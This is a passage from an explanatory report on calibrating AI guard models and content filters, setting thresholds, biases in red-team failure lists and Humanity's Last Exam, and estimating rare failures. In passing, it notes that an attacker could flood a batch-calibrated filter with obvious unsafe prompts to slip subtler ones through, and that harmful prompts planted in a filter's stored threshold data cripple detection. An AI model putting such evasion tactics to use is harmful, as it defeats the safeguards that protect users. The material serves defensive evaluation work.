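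The service blocks every input whose unsafe score reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it follows the more probable label. A lower threshold causes fewer misses (unsafe inputs let through) but more false alarms (safe inputs blocked).

### Calibration on ordinary and adversarial prompts

Liu and colleagues tested nine open guard models on 12 public datasets. Six can judge both prompts and replies, and three judge only replies. The adversarial prompts in one dataset disguise harmful requests so that a chatbot will answer them. The table shows the ECE for prompts.

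| Guard model | Average of seven standard datasets | Undisguised harmful requests (one of the seven) | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5% | 68.1% | 69.3% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9% | 30.3% | 59.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1% | 8.8% | 46.2% |
| Aegis Guard Defensive | 22.7% | 50.5% | 40.4% |
| Aegis Guard Permissive | 22.0% | 59.4% | 54.4% |
| WildGuard | 14.4% | 6.3% | 34.9% |

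Every model was much worse calibrated on the adversarial prompts than on the standard datasets, but the disguises may not be the only reason. The adversarial prompts all seem to be harmful, while most of the standard datasets include many safe prompts. The undisguised harmful requests are a fairer comparison, though they differ from the requests in the adversarial prompts. Llama Guard 2, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard were much worse calibrated on the adversarial prompts than on the undisguised requests, the original Llama Guard was about the same on both, and the two Aegis models were slightly better on the adversarial prompts.

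Liu and colleagues describe most of the models as overconfident, but overconfidence can't explain all of WildGuard's expected calibration error of 35 points. Its F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, was 92.8% on the adversarial prompts. If those prompts were all harmful, WildGuard caught about 87% of them, so overconfidence in the labels it got wrong can account for at most 13 of the 35 points. The rest must come from correct labels with scores that were too low.

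Adversarial prompts affected calibration less when the models judged the chatbot's reply. The average ECE for replies was 21.3% on the standard datasets and 20.3% on the adversarial one. Calibration varied a lot depending on which chatbot had written the reply. The original Llama Guard had an ECE of 10.5% on replies from Llama 2 and 49.4% on replies from Solar, although each set had fewer than 70 replies.

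The models also partly classified the prompt when they were supposed to classify the reply. When the researchers replaced the reply with a single space, Llama Guard 3 gave "safe" an average probability of 63% after safe prompts and 16% after unsafe ones.

Newer guard models may be better calibrated. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) report an expected calibration error (ECE) of 13.8% for Qwen3Guard and 8.8% for their own model, which compares how well each label explains the text. But in *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) found that every public guard model they tested had an ECE above 30% on at least one unfamiliar kind of input, such as a log of an agent's actions.

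### Three corrections

Liu and colleagues tried three ways of correcting the scores without retraining the models. The first was temperature scaling, with the temperature fitted on one of the standard datasets.

The second, contextual calibration, needs no labelled examples. It measures the model's bias on an input with no content, here a single space, and removes that bias from every other score. Llama Guard 2 gave the space a 98.9% probability of being safe, so it leans strongly towards "safe" before it has read anything. The method divides each label's probability by its probability on the blank input, which is the same as subtracting the bias from the logarithms, and then rescales the results to sum to 1:

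new unsafe score = (p/b) / (p/b + (1 − p)/(1 − b))

Here p is the old unsafe score and b is the unsafe score of the blank input. For Llama Guard 2, b is 0.011, so a prompt with an old score of 0.05 gets a new score of 0.83.

The third method, batch calibration, uses the same formula, but b is the average unsafe score over a batch of real inputs, which don't need labels either. The table shows the average ECE over all models that could do each task.

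| Correction | Standard prompts | Adversarial prompts | Standard replies | Replies to adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.1% | 50.8% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| Temperature scaling | 20.5% | 49.1% | 19.8% | 18.1% |
| Contextual calibration | 21.5% | 43.9% | 26.4% | 24.6% |
| Batch calibration | 25.7% | 54.2% | 21.4% | 17.9% |

Liu and colleagues recommend contextual calibration for prompts and temperature scaling for replies. Contextual calibration helped most on adversarial prompts, and it lowered the average ECE on standard prompts for every model except WildGuard. Temperature scaling worked best on standard replies, but batch calibration did about as well on replies to adversarial prompts. None of the methods brought the ECE on adversarial prompts close to an acceptable level.

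Contextual calibration can also change the labels. The new score is above 0.5 exactly when the old one is above b, so the correction has the same effect on labels as lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.011 for Llama Guard 2 and to 0.005 for WildGuard. WildGuard's ECE fell to 0.2% or less on two datasets that contain only unsafe prompts, but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on one where most prompts are safe. These changes would be expected if the corrected model labeled nearly everything unsafe. The improvement on adversarial prompts may partly have the same cause, and a dataset without safe prompts can't reveal the false alarms.

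When most of a batch is unsafe, the average unsafe score is high, so batch calibration lowers the unsafe score of every prompt. On the two datasets with only unsafe prompts, it raised Llama Guard 3's expected calibration error from 7.6% to 24.9% and from 8.8% to 23.3%. An attacker could perhaps exploit this by flooding a filter with obviously unsafe prompts to get subtler ones through.

Temperature scaling worked better with data from the same source as the test prompts. Fitting the temperature on 100 such examples lowered Llama Guard 3's ECE on the test prompts from 20.5% to 16.4%, while the temperature fitted on the other dataset lowered it only to 20.4%.

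### What a new score does to an old threshold

Temperature scaling doesn't change labels, so a filter with a threshold of 0.5 makes the same decisions as before. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Detection to Decision* on Prompt Guard 2, a filter for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that a language model will read. The filter missed 39,119 of 41,981 attacks and gave the missed ones an average attack score of 0.011. Temperature scaling raised that average to 0.287, but the filter still missed the same attacks.

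At any threshold other than 0.5, temperature scaling changes decisions unless the developer moves the threshold too. Suppose a filter blocks inputs with an unsafe score of at least 0.9, and the developer fits a temperature of 2. An old score of 0.9 becomes 0.75. If the threshold stays at 0.9, the filter now blocks only inputs whose old score was at least 0.988, so it is more permissive even though its scores are better calibrated. If the threshold were 0.1, leaving it unchanged would make the filter much stricter.

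Some filters produce hardly any intermediate scores at which to set a threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guard model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and 99.8% of its scores were at 0 or 1. With false alarms limited to 1%, the model kept only about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful content.

A filter with a low ECE can still miss many harmful items. Hu's *Safety-Flag* compared general-purpose language models as content filters. Of the five in the main ranking, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE, at 0.127, but missed 54% of harmful items, more than any other.

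An overall ECE can also hide poor calibration on attacks. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) measured an ECE of 0.062 for a version of Prompt Guard 2 on a mixture of harmless documents and documents with harmful instructions inserted. The ECE on the attacks alone was 0.907, but they made up only 60 of the 838 documents.

### One threshold or two

In an invented example, a developer sets a threshold of 0.5 on ordinary traffic of 99,000 safe and 1,000 unsafe prompts. A red team then finds a new way to disguise requests, and 2,000 prompts in this style start to arrive. Some of them are harmless, because people also use the style for innocent purposes.

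| Prompts | Number | Blocked at 0.5 | Blocked at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, safe | 99,000 | 1% | 8% |
| Ordinary, unsafe | 1,000 | 90% | 97% |
| New class, safe | 1,500 | 2% | 20% |
| New class, unsafe | 500 | 10% | 80% |

Before the new class appeared, the filter missed 100 of 1,000 unsafe prompts, or 10%. Now it misses 550 of 1,500, or 37%. The developer can lower the threshold for all prompts or only for the new class.

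| Threshold | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for all prompts | 550 | 1,020 |
| 0.1 for all prompts | 130 | 8,220 |
| 0.1 for the new class, 0.5 for the rest | 200 | 1,290 |

Lowering the threshold only for the new class prevents 350 misses and adds 270 false alarms. Lowering it for all other prompts as well prevents another 70 misses but adds 6,930 false alarms, or 99 for each extra unsafe prompt caught.

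The two thresholds make sense because the same score corresponds to a different risk in each group. Among prompts with a score between 0.1 and 0.5, 70 of 7,000 ordinary prompts (1%) are unsafe, compared with 350 of 620 (56%) in the new class. Recalibrating the new class separately would raise those 620 scores to 0.56, so the filter would block those prompts at its existing threshold of 0.5.

Blocking the ordinary prompts with scores between 0.1 and 0.5 would reduce total harm only if a miss were more than 99 times as harmful as a false alarm. That may be true of instructions for building a weapon, but probably not of rude language.

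Separate thresholds also seem more reliable on new data. In tests of filters for language models' tool calls, *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) found that using a separate fixed threshold for each role kept risk within the allowed level in 19 of 24 conditions, compared with 14 for a single fixed threshold.

Another option is to send inputs with low confidence scores to a reviewer, but this doesn't catch the worst misses, which the filter labels harmless with high confidence. To miss no more than 1% of attacks, Lan and colleagues had to send over 91.8% of inputs to a second language model, and the combined system still blocked more than 40% of harmless inputs. Attacks made up 88% of their test set, so these figures don't predict the workload of an ordinary service.

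### Recalibrating a filter in use

A real filter can miss a class of attacks because their scores lie just below the threshold. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested filters that read a chatbot's internal activity instead of its text. They set thresholds to allow 5% false alarms on prompts from real users, then measured detection separately for 12 kinds of attack. On Llama 2, a filter called MTK caught only 11.4% of one kind, although its AUC for that kind was 0.942. A slightly lower threshold raised detection to 100%, while false alarms rose only from 5.4% to 7.6%. Lowering the threshold for all prompts would add fairly few false alarms here, so it is worth measuring the increase before building a separate detector for the class.

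MTK compares each prompt with a bank of 1,600 reference prompts. The researchers also tried replacing 200 of the malicious reference prompts with prompts resembling the missed attack. They then reset the threshold to allow 5% false alarms again.

| Chatbot model | Detection of the targeted attack | Average detection of the other 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.2% → 100% | 78.5% → 72.7% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% → 100% | 56.3% → 49.2% |
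| Mistral | 43.8% → 32.4% | 47.2% → 9.5% |

On two of the models, the repair worked but moderately reduced detection of other attacks. On Mistral, it made every result worse, including detection of the attack it was meant to catch. A developer who tested only the red team's attack on Llama 3 would have seen a complete success. None of the attackers in these tests adapted to the filter, so the repaired versions might do worse against a new red team.

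Pham and colleagues had more success with retraining. They trained a small guard model to treat 1,000 safety cases consistently across several formats, such as prompts, conversations and agent logs. The training also penalised overconfidence more than underconfidence. On three tests with unfamiliar formats, the average ECE fell by 35 percentage points and F1 rose by 45. The tests did not include deliberate attacks on the retrained model.

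After any such change, the developer has to set the threshold again. Cisco's *Consistent Security Model Deployment with FPR Calibration* describes doing this before each release, so that a customer who chose to have about one in 1,000 requests flagged doesn't get one in 200. Because the method uses only the scores of harmless inputs, it can keep the false-alarm rate steady but can't show whether the new version catches more attacks.

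The filter can also need a new threshold when only the chatbot has changed. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) kept an internal filter unchanged while they updated the chatbot's model. In the worst case, false alarms rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although the AUC hardly changed. Resetting the threshold using stored harmless prompts brought the rate back to about 1%.

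The harmless prompts used to set a filter's threshold have to resemble the prompts that real users send. When Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold on a curated set of instructions, the false alarm rate on real users' prompts was between 11.6% and 27.2% instead of 5%. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a threshold that gave no false alarms on 192 harmless replies was also tested on 192 replies to new tasks, where it gave 15 false alarms for one model and 69 for another.

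The stored prompts also have to be harmless. To flag 1% of 1,000 stored prompts, the developer puts the threshold at about the tenth-highest score. Shire and Kim replaced 1% of the stored prompts with the highest-scoring harmful prompts. These had the ten highest scores and raised the threshold so much that the filter caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. A red team's prompts could accidentally have the same effect if the developer takes the stored prompts from recent traffic without first removing the red team's.

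## Humanity's Last Exam and questions chosen because models failed them

A red team's findings can distort an accuracy figure as easily as they can distort a filter's threshold, because a list of failures leaves out everything the model got right. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), one of the best-known tests of language models, is a large example. It has 2,500 hard academic questions, and its organisers considered a question only if the leading models of the time did badly on it.

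### How the organisers chose the questions

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI created Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). They offered $500,000 in prizes, and nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions on subjects from mathematics to the humanities.

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) first tested each question for *Humanity's Last Exam* on several models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Every model had to get a free-form question wrong, and on multiple-choice questions the models together had to do no better than chance. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then picked the best of those. In early 2025 the organisers also removed some questions that a model could answer with web search but not without it.

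Evaluators tell each model to explain its reasoning, give an answer and state its confidence from 0% to 100%. A second language model compares the answer with the answer key. The reported calibration error differs slightly from the ECE because evaluators square the gap in each bin before averaging, then take the square root of the average. Large gaps therefore count for more, and the result is never lower than the ECE for the same bins.

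The official leaderboard page, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, reports initial accuracy below 10% and calibration errors above 80%, and calls this strong evidence that all the models were making things up. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) objects to using calibration error this way, because a model that always answers wrongly and states 0% confidence would still have a calibration error of zero.

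### Models used in the filtering and later ones

The table shows leaderboard results for four models that the organisers used to filter questions and for several later models. The last column adds each model's accuracy and calibration error. This sum is the highest that the model's average stated confidence could have been, because average overconfidence can't exceed calibration error.

| Model | Used in filtering | Accuracy | Calibration error | Highest possible average confidence |
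|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7% | 89% | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1% | 84% | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% | 88% | 93% |
| o1 | Yes | 8.0% | 83% | 91% |
| Best model in August 2025 | No | 25.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No | 36.2% | 47% | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | No | 44.3% | 38% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | No | 46.4% | 51% | 97% |
| Second-best model in late 2026 | No | 46.5% | 20% | 67% |
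| Best model in late 2026 | No | 54.8% | 39% | 94% |

The best model's calibration error is less than half of GPT-4o's, but that may be entirely because it gets more answers right. A model that always states 93% confidence would have a calibration error of 90 points at 3% accuracy and 38 points at 55%. The second-best model, however, is about as accurate as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on the same questions, so its much lower calibration error must come from the confidence it states.

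Other test runs give similar accuracies. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 53% despite refusing to answer 9% of the questions. If the refusals counted as wrong, it answered about 58% of the remaining questions correctly.

The first four models' accuracy is low because of how the organisers chose the questions. Phan and colleagues describe the low scores as "partially by design". The filter did not use later models' answers, so those models' chance errors did not affect which questions were chosen. But a question that four leading models got wrong in 2024 is probably harder than average for their successors too. A later model's accuracy of 54.8% is therefore a fair measure of its performance on HLE, but probably underestimates its accuracy on academic questions in general.

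### What selection does to a calibrated model

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers at 90% confidence and gets 900 right, so it is perfectly calibrated. If someone keeps only the 100 failures, the same model seems to be wrong every time at 90% confidence, and its expected calibration error (ECE) rises from zero to 0.9.

A developer who acted on that 0.9 by recalibrating on the 100 failures would lower every score to zero. The Brier score on the full 1,000 answers would then worsen from 0.09 to 0.90, because the model would assign zero confidence to answers that are right 90% of the time.

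The same thing happened to the models in HLE's filter, though nobody can say exactly how much it contributed to their calibration errors. Of the 70,000 attempts, about 57,000 didn't pass. If GPT-4o answered all of those correctly, it was right on about 81% of all the attempts, but it could have been right on far fewer. If it stated 90% confidence throughout, it was overconfident by about 87 points on the questions that passed and by at least 9 points, possibly several times that, on all the attempts. The questions that passed can't narrow that range.

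The overconfidence is still real. HLE questions look hard, so a well-calibrated model should give lower confidence scores on them, as the second-best model of late 2026 seems to do.

Choosing questions because models failed them also raises the share with wrong answer keys. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 candidate questions have a wrong key, and that a model answers 90% of the other 980 correctly. It fails 98 of those and will normally be marked wrong on all 20 with bad keys. Keeping only the failures raises the share of bad keys from 2% to 17% (20 of 118). For HLE, Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagree with 15.4% of the answers. Disagreement doesn't prove that a key is wrong, but if all those keys were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly with 100% confidence would have a measured calibration error of about 15 points.

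*HLE-Verified* (2026) tested eight newer models on the original questions and on a revised set, running each question five times to reduce the effect of luck. The exam's organisers maintain an updated version, HLE-Rolling, and its September 2026 release replaced some easy questions with harder ones. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that ranks models, has switched to a refined set of 1,000 questions. These revisions should make the answers more reliable. But if "easy" means that current models get the question right, replacing easy questions again favours questions that models fail, this time newer models.

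### What a list of failures can show

The search for confident errors predates the chatbots. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2015), in *Beat the Machine*, paid online workers to find web pages that a classifier would get wrong, such as hate speech it considered harmless. The workers earned more when the classifier was confident in its mistake. They found errors that random checks of the classifier's confident answers mostly missed. A paid search like this finds many errors but doesn't measure how often the classifier is wrong. Measuring that rate requires a random check, which may find hardly any errors.

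One genuine failure proves that a model can fail in that way, but the number of failures people find depends partly on how hard they look. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports on a three-week contest with $50,000 in prizes for tasks that leading models still fail. Doubling the prizes would probably bring in more failures, even though the models would be no worse.

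A pattern in a list of failures may also be misleading. Suppose 40 of the 100 failures in the example involve converting units. The list would be the same whether 50 or 400 of the 1,000 questions were unit conversions. If 50 were, the model got only 20% of them right and has a serious weakness. If 400 were, it got 90% right, the same as on everything else.

A list of questions can help show whether a later model has improved, as long as the questions weren't chosen because the earlier model failed them. Suppose two models each get 900 of 1,000 questions right and make unrelated mistakes. On the 100 questions that the first model failed, the second will get about 90 right. It seems to have improved from 0% to 90%, but it also fails about 90 questions that the first got right, and those aren't on the list. On HLE, comparing two later models avoids this particular problem, but comparing GPT-4o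 with a 2026 model exaggerates the progress.

Running the old model again on its own failures removes some of the bias. It would get about 90 of its 100 failures right if its mistakes were random, and none if it always fails on the same questions. The filtering models scored between 2.7% and 8.0% on the finished HLE, so most of their failures were persistent. Some of those points are probably lucky guesses, since about 24% of the questions are multiple choice, and with five options each, guessing would give nearly 5% overall. Phan and colleagues therefore warn against reading small differences near zero as progress.

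A later model may also have seen the public questions in training. The organisers keep a private set to check for this, but it does not correct for selection, because they describe its questions as equally difficult, and a question counted as difficult partly because models failed it.

### Measuring the suspected class on fresh questions

To find out how far a confidence score should fall, someone has to go back to inputs that nobody selected for failure.

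1. **Describe the class.** The evaluator writes down what the failures seem to share, using only features visible before the model answers, such as "converts between two units of volume". Two people who apply the description separately should mostly agree on which questions fit.

2. **Collect new cases.** These can come from ordinary traffic, or from people who write questions to fit the description. Nobody involved may see the model's answers or drop a question for being too easy. The original failures stay out, because the evaluator already knows how they ended.

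3. **Fix the number of cases in advance.** An evaluator who stops as soon as the result looks bad enough is selecting failures again.

4. **Check the answer key first.** Correcting only the questions that the model got wrong would make it look better than it is.

5. **Run the model and count everything.** The evaluator records accuracy and average confidence on the class, and on a similar sample from outside it.

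Suppose the evaluator draws 200 fresh unit conversions, and the model gets 150 right while stating 90% confidence each time. Its accuracy is 75%, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, so its confidence score for unit conversions should fall from 0.90 to about 0.75. An estimate based only on the list of failures would have been zero. If accuracy on other questions is still around 90%, their scores can stay the same. To calculate a new overall figure, the evaluator also needs to know how common unit conversions are in use.

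An evaluator who tries twenty descriptions will probably find a class that looks weak by chance, so the weakest class needs a second fresh sample before anyone relies on its result.

The same steps would work for HLE. The organisers could commission questions on the same subjects, with the same instructions and human review, but skip the test against the models. The difference in accuracy between the new and existing questions would show roughly how much that test affects accuracy.

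*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) goes part of the way towards sampling a class. It is a Google benchmark, separate from Humanity's Last Exam, made of everyday tasks such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture. The researchers started with prompts that are simple for people and that a model would be surprising to fail, then built a family of four related prompts from each. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, so even tasks picked for their embarrassing failures can have a low error rate. The same models passed whole families only 85.8% of the time on average. Most of that drop would occur even if errors were independent, because a model with a 3% error rate would then get all four prompts right 88.5% of the time (0.97⁴).

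### When failures are the right sample

Some people would object that a fresh random sample measures the wrong thing. An attacker who has found a prompt that works will send it again, and the model's accuracy on that prompt is close to zero, whatever its accuracy on similar ones. Many ordinary users also bring a model problems that they couldn't solve themselves or that a cheaper model just got wrong. A company that sends questions to its best model only after a smaller one has failed is filtering them much as HLE did. That company needs to know its best model's accuracy on the smaller model's failures, which a sample of all questions would overestimate.

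The inputs in an evaluation should be selected the way they will be in actual use, so a score that people rely on against attackers shouldn't be based on inputs from friendly users. But the red team's list is a good substitute for attackers' inputs only if attackers search the way the red team did, and they may not. Attackers also change their methods after a repair, as KataGo's retrained opponents did.

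Estimating how often attackers succeed requires a count of all their attempts, not just a list of the successful ones. HLE's organisers kept such a count, and about 19% of attempts by experts trying to write questions the models would fail were successful. If each attempt had the same independent chance, ten attempts would produce at least one success 87% of the time. Some contributors must have been much better at it than others, and the figure applies to the models of 2024. It is still a better guide to the risk from a determined person than the models' near-zero accuracy on the questions that got past them, and a red team can get the same kind of figure by logging its unsuccessful attempts.

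## Revising a 99% reliability figure for one type of task

Once an evaluator has used fresh cases to measure a model's reliability on a weak class of inputs, the published figure for the whole type of task needs revising too. It may hardly change or may fall a long way, depending on how common those inputs are in use.

Suppose a company uses a model to read the amount due on invoices. The model got 99% right on a test set that contained only typed invoices. A red team notices that the model misreads handwritten ones, so the company collects 100 new handwritten invoices, and the model reads 40 correctly.

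### The share of the weak class

As with the hidden classes of X-rays, the new overall accuracy is a weighted average:

new accuracy = (1 − share) × 0.99 + share × 0.40

| Share of handwritten invoices | Overall accuracy | Errors per 100,000 invoices |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.0% | 1,000 |
| 0.5% | 98.7% | 1,295 |
| 6.8% | 95.0% | about 5,000 |
| 20% | 87.2% | 12,800 |

Few people would notice the difference at a share of 0.5%. If fraudsters learn that the model misreads handwriting and raise the share to 20%, the company gets nearly 13 times as many errors as it expected.

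Error counts show the change more clearly than percentages. A fall from 99% to 95% accuracy means five times as many errors for someone to correct. The fall matters more when many answers must all be right. For example, the chance that the model reads a batch of 20 invoices without an error falls from 82% to 36%.

The company should make this correction only because the test set lacked handwritten invoices. If 0.5% of the test set had been handwritten invoices, the 99% would already include the errors on them, and the correction would count those errors twice.

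If software can tell handwritten invoices from typed ones, the company should keep two confidence scores, 0.99 for typed invoices and 0.40 for handwritten ones. Unlike the overall figure, these scores don't depend on the share of invoices that are handwritten. The table gives the Brier score for four ways of setting the confidence scores.

| Confidence scores | Brier score at a 0.5% share | Brier score at a 20% share |
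|---|---|---|
| 0.99 for every invoice | 0.0128 | 0.126 |
| The new overall accuracy for every invoice | 0.0128 | 0.112 |
| 0.90 for every invoice | 0.0204 | 0.112 |
| 0.99 for typed, 0.40 for handwritten | 0.0111 | 0.056 |

At the low share, a general cut to 0.90 is worse than no change, as with the citation requests. At the high share, the cut helps, but using two scores is still twice as good.

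### How certain the new figure is

The 40% comes from only 100 invoices. A Beta distribution describes how plausible each possible accuracy is given the test results. If every accuracy from 0 to 1 seemed equally plausible before the test, then r right answers and w wrong ones give Beta(r + 1, w + 1), which has a mean of (r + 1)/(r + w + 2). With 40 right and 60 wrong, the result is Beta(41, 61). Its mean is 40.2%, and there is a 95% chance that the true accuracy on handwritten invoices is between 31% and 50%.

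With only 100 invoices, the starting assumption affects the estimate. Starting from Beta(99, 1), because the model is usually right 99% of the time, would give an estimate of 69.5% from the same invoices. But that starting point assumes handwritten invoices are like ordinary ones, which the red team had already found a reason to doubt.

If handwriting makes up 0.5% of the total, the uncertainty about it barely affects the overall figure, which stays between 98.66% and 98.75%. If it makes up 20%, the overall figure could be between 85.4% and 89.2%.

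Other uncertainties matter more when the share is low. If the original test set had 2,000 invoices, the 99% has a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points, more than the whole correction. The company may not know the share very well either. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, give a range for the expected share of a class when only a short record of real use is available:

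m/(M + s) to (m + s)/(M + s)

Here m of the M recorded inputs belong to the class, and a larger s gives a more cautious range. If 2 of 400 recorded invoices were handwritten and s is 2, the share of handwritten invoices is between 0.5% and 1.0%, and the overall accuracy is between 98.4% and 98.7%.

Now suppose the company retrains the model, and it reads 300 new handwritten invoices without an error. Its failure rate on handwritten invoices may still be above zero. If the rate were p, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 1%. More generally, after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, a result called the rule of three.

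The 300 successes are therefore only just enough to support a score of 0.99 for handwritten invoices. With one failure, the limit on the failure rate is about 4.7/n, so the company would need around 470 trials for the same score. A score of 0.999 would require 3,000 trials without a failure. The trials must also be independent and typical of the class, and 300 invoices in one person's handwriting would be neither.

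Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, recommends basing decisions on the upper limit of the failure rate rather than the best estimate. In an invented example, a customer-support model is acceptable only if it fails seriously in fewer than 2.5% of conversations. The estimate is 1.8%, but the upper limit is 2.9%, so the evidence doesn't yet justify accepting the model.

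### Weighting failures by how often inputs occur

Software engineers call the distribution of inputs in actual use an operational profile. It is the same idea as the deployment distribution, and the share of handwritten invoices is a very simple example. In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021), the researchers divide the possible inputs into many small cells instead of two classes:

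failure rate in use = Σᵢ (chance that an input falls in cell i) × (failure rate in cell i)

Their method has four steps.

1. **Divide the inputs.** The cells must be small enough that all inputs in a cell should get the same label. The researchers measure the smallest distance between two known examples with different labels and make the cells slightly smaller than that.
2. **Estimate the profile.** They smooth over the known examples to estimate how often an input falls in each cell.
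3. **Test each cell.** They draw random inputs from the cell and count how many the model gets wrong. This measures the model's local robustness.
4. **Add up the results**, using the formula above.

The table shows how much the weighting matters.

| Data | Errors on the test set | Average failure rate of the cells | Failure rate weighted by use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points on a square | 1.8% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
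| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 2.4% | 10.7% | 3.7% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 8.5% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

On the square, the weighting raised the failure rate because failures were concentrated near the boundary between the two labels, where many of the points also lay. On the digits, it cut the rate by about two thirds because inputs rarely fell in the worst cells. The image results are rough, since there were too many cells to test them all and the researchers covered only the most common ones.

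The method can miss the kind of weakness that a red team looks for. If a cell has no labelled example, the method treats the model's most common answer there as correct. Suppose there are two possible labels and the model is right on only 40% of the inputs in such a cell. The method would treat the wrong label as correct and estimate a failure rate of 40% instead of 60%. If the model were always wrong in the cell, the estimate would be zero. Zhao and colleagues accept that such cells need a different detection method or human labelling.

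*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) applies a version of this method to a simulated underwater vehicle and a real ground vehicle that recognised traffic signs. Adversarial training lowered the underwater vehicle's estimated failure rate. On the ground vehicle, it reduced a standard measure of detection quality from 0.98 to about 0.81, and the researchers warn that a loss this large can outweigh the gain in robustness.

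Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, applied operational profiles to language models. GPT-4o answered 90.9% of a set of yes-or-no reading questions correctly, but only 55.2% of a set of high-school reading questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.0% and 84.0%. The researchers then varied the share of high-school questions. Weighting the accuracies by those shares gives these overall figures:

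| Share of high-school questions | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87.3% | 89.4% |
| 51.7% | 72.4% | 86.9% |
| 90% | 58.8% | 84.6% |

Someone with mostly yes-or-no questions would find the two models about equally good, while someone with mostly high-school questions would find GPT-4o far worse. The shares are illustrative and don't come from real users. The 55.2% figure is also doubtful, because the researchers' description of their results ranks GPT-4o second of four models on the high-school questions, which can't be right if it scored 55.2% and the others scored at least 82%.

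A language model's profile also has to cover the different ways people word the same request. Zhao cites tests in which changing only a prompt's format, not its meaning, moved a Llama model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. A figure measured with one standard prompt may therefore be wrong even if the mix of tasks is right.

### Forecasting failures too rare for a test

An operational profile can't give a failure rate for inputs that nobody has tested. This matters most for very large services, where a one-in-a-million failure may happen every day. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to forecast such failures from a few hundred or a few thousand queries.

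They estimate each query's elicitation probability, which is how likely it is to produce a harmful answer. A query that gets a harmful answer once in 1,000 tries has an elicitation probability of 0.001. A tester who tries it once will almost certainly record a pass, but the 0.001 measures how close the query is to causing a failure.

The method converts each elicitation probability p to ψ = −ln(−ln p), which stretches out the differences between very small probabilities. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, suggests that at the top end the following is often close to a straight line:

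ln(fraction of queries with a value above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest values in the test and extend the line to rarer queries. The table gives an invented example with 1,000 test queries.

| How rare such a query is | Elicitation probability | How it is known |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.00000001 | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0001 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | Forecast |
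| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | Forecast |

The probabilities are 10⁻⁸, 10⁻⁴, 10⁻² and 10⁻¹, so each step halves the exponent. Even the worst test query almost never causes a failure, but the developer should expect about one in 100,000 queries to cause a failure a tenth of the time.

The researchers tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance and measured the probability that a model would give a particular harmful answer. They then compared the probability forecast for the worst query with the highest probability found in a larger set.

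Forecasts of the worst of 90,000 queries, based on 900 queries, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sizes tested, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the values instead of a line to the highest ten, had an average error of a factor of about 250. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line.

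The researchers also ran a smaller, more realistic test, in which they sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key piece of information. Their forecasts of when the worst query's probability would exceed 0.5 were correct 75% of the time. Developers can use forecasts like these to see that a failure is likely to appear, but the forecasts are much too rough to distinguish 99.0% from 98.7%.

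Jones and colleagues tested forecasts only for up to 1,000 times as many queries as in the test, and they assume that the test queries come from the same distribution as the queries in use and that attackers don't adapt to the model. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show how badly the method can do when a rare kind of input is missing from the test. If one query in 10,000 belongs to a particularly dangerous class, a test of 1,000 queries will probably contain none, while a million queries in use will contain about 100. The line then describes only the other queries, and its forecast may be far too low.

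The method was also tested on real user prompts marked as toxic, using the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven language models, the forecast was lower than the highest probability in the larger set of prompts.

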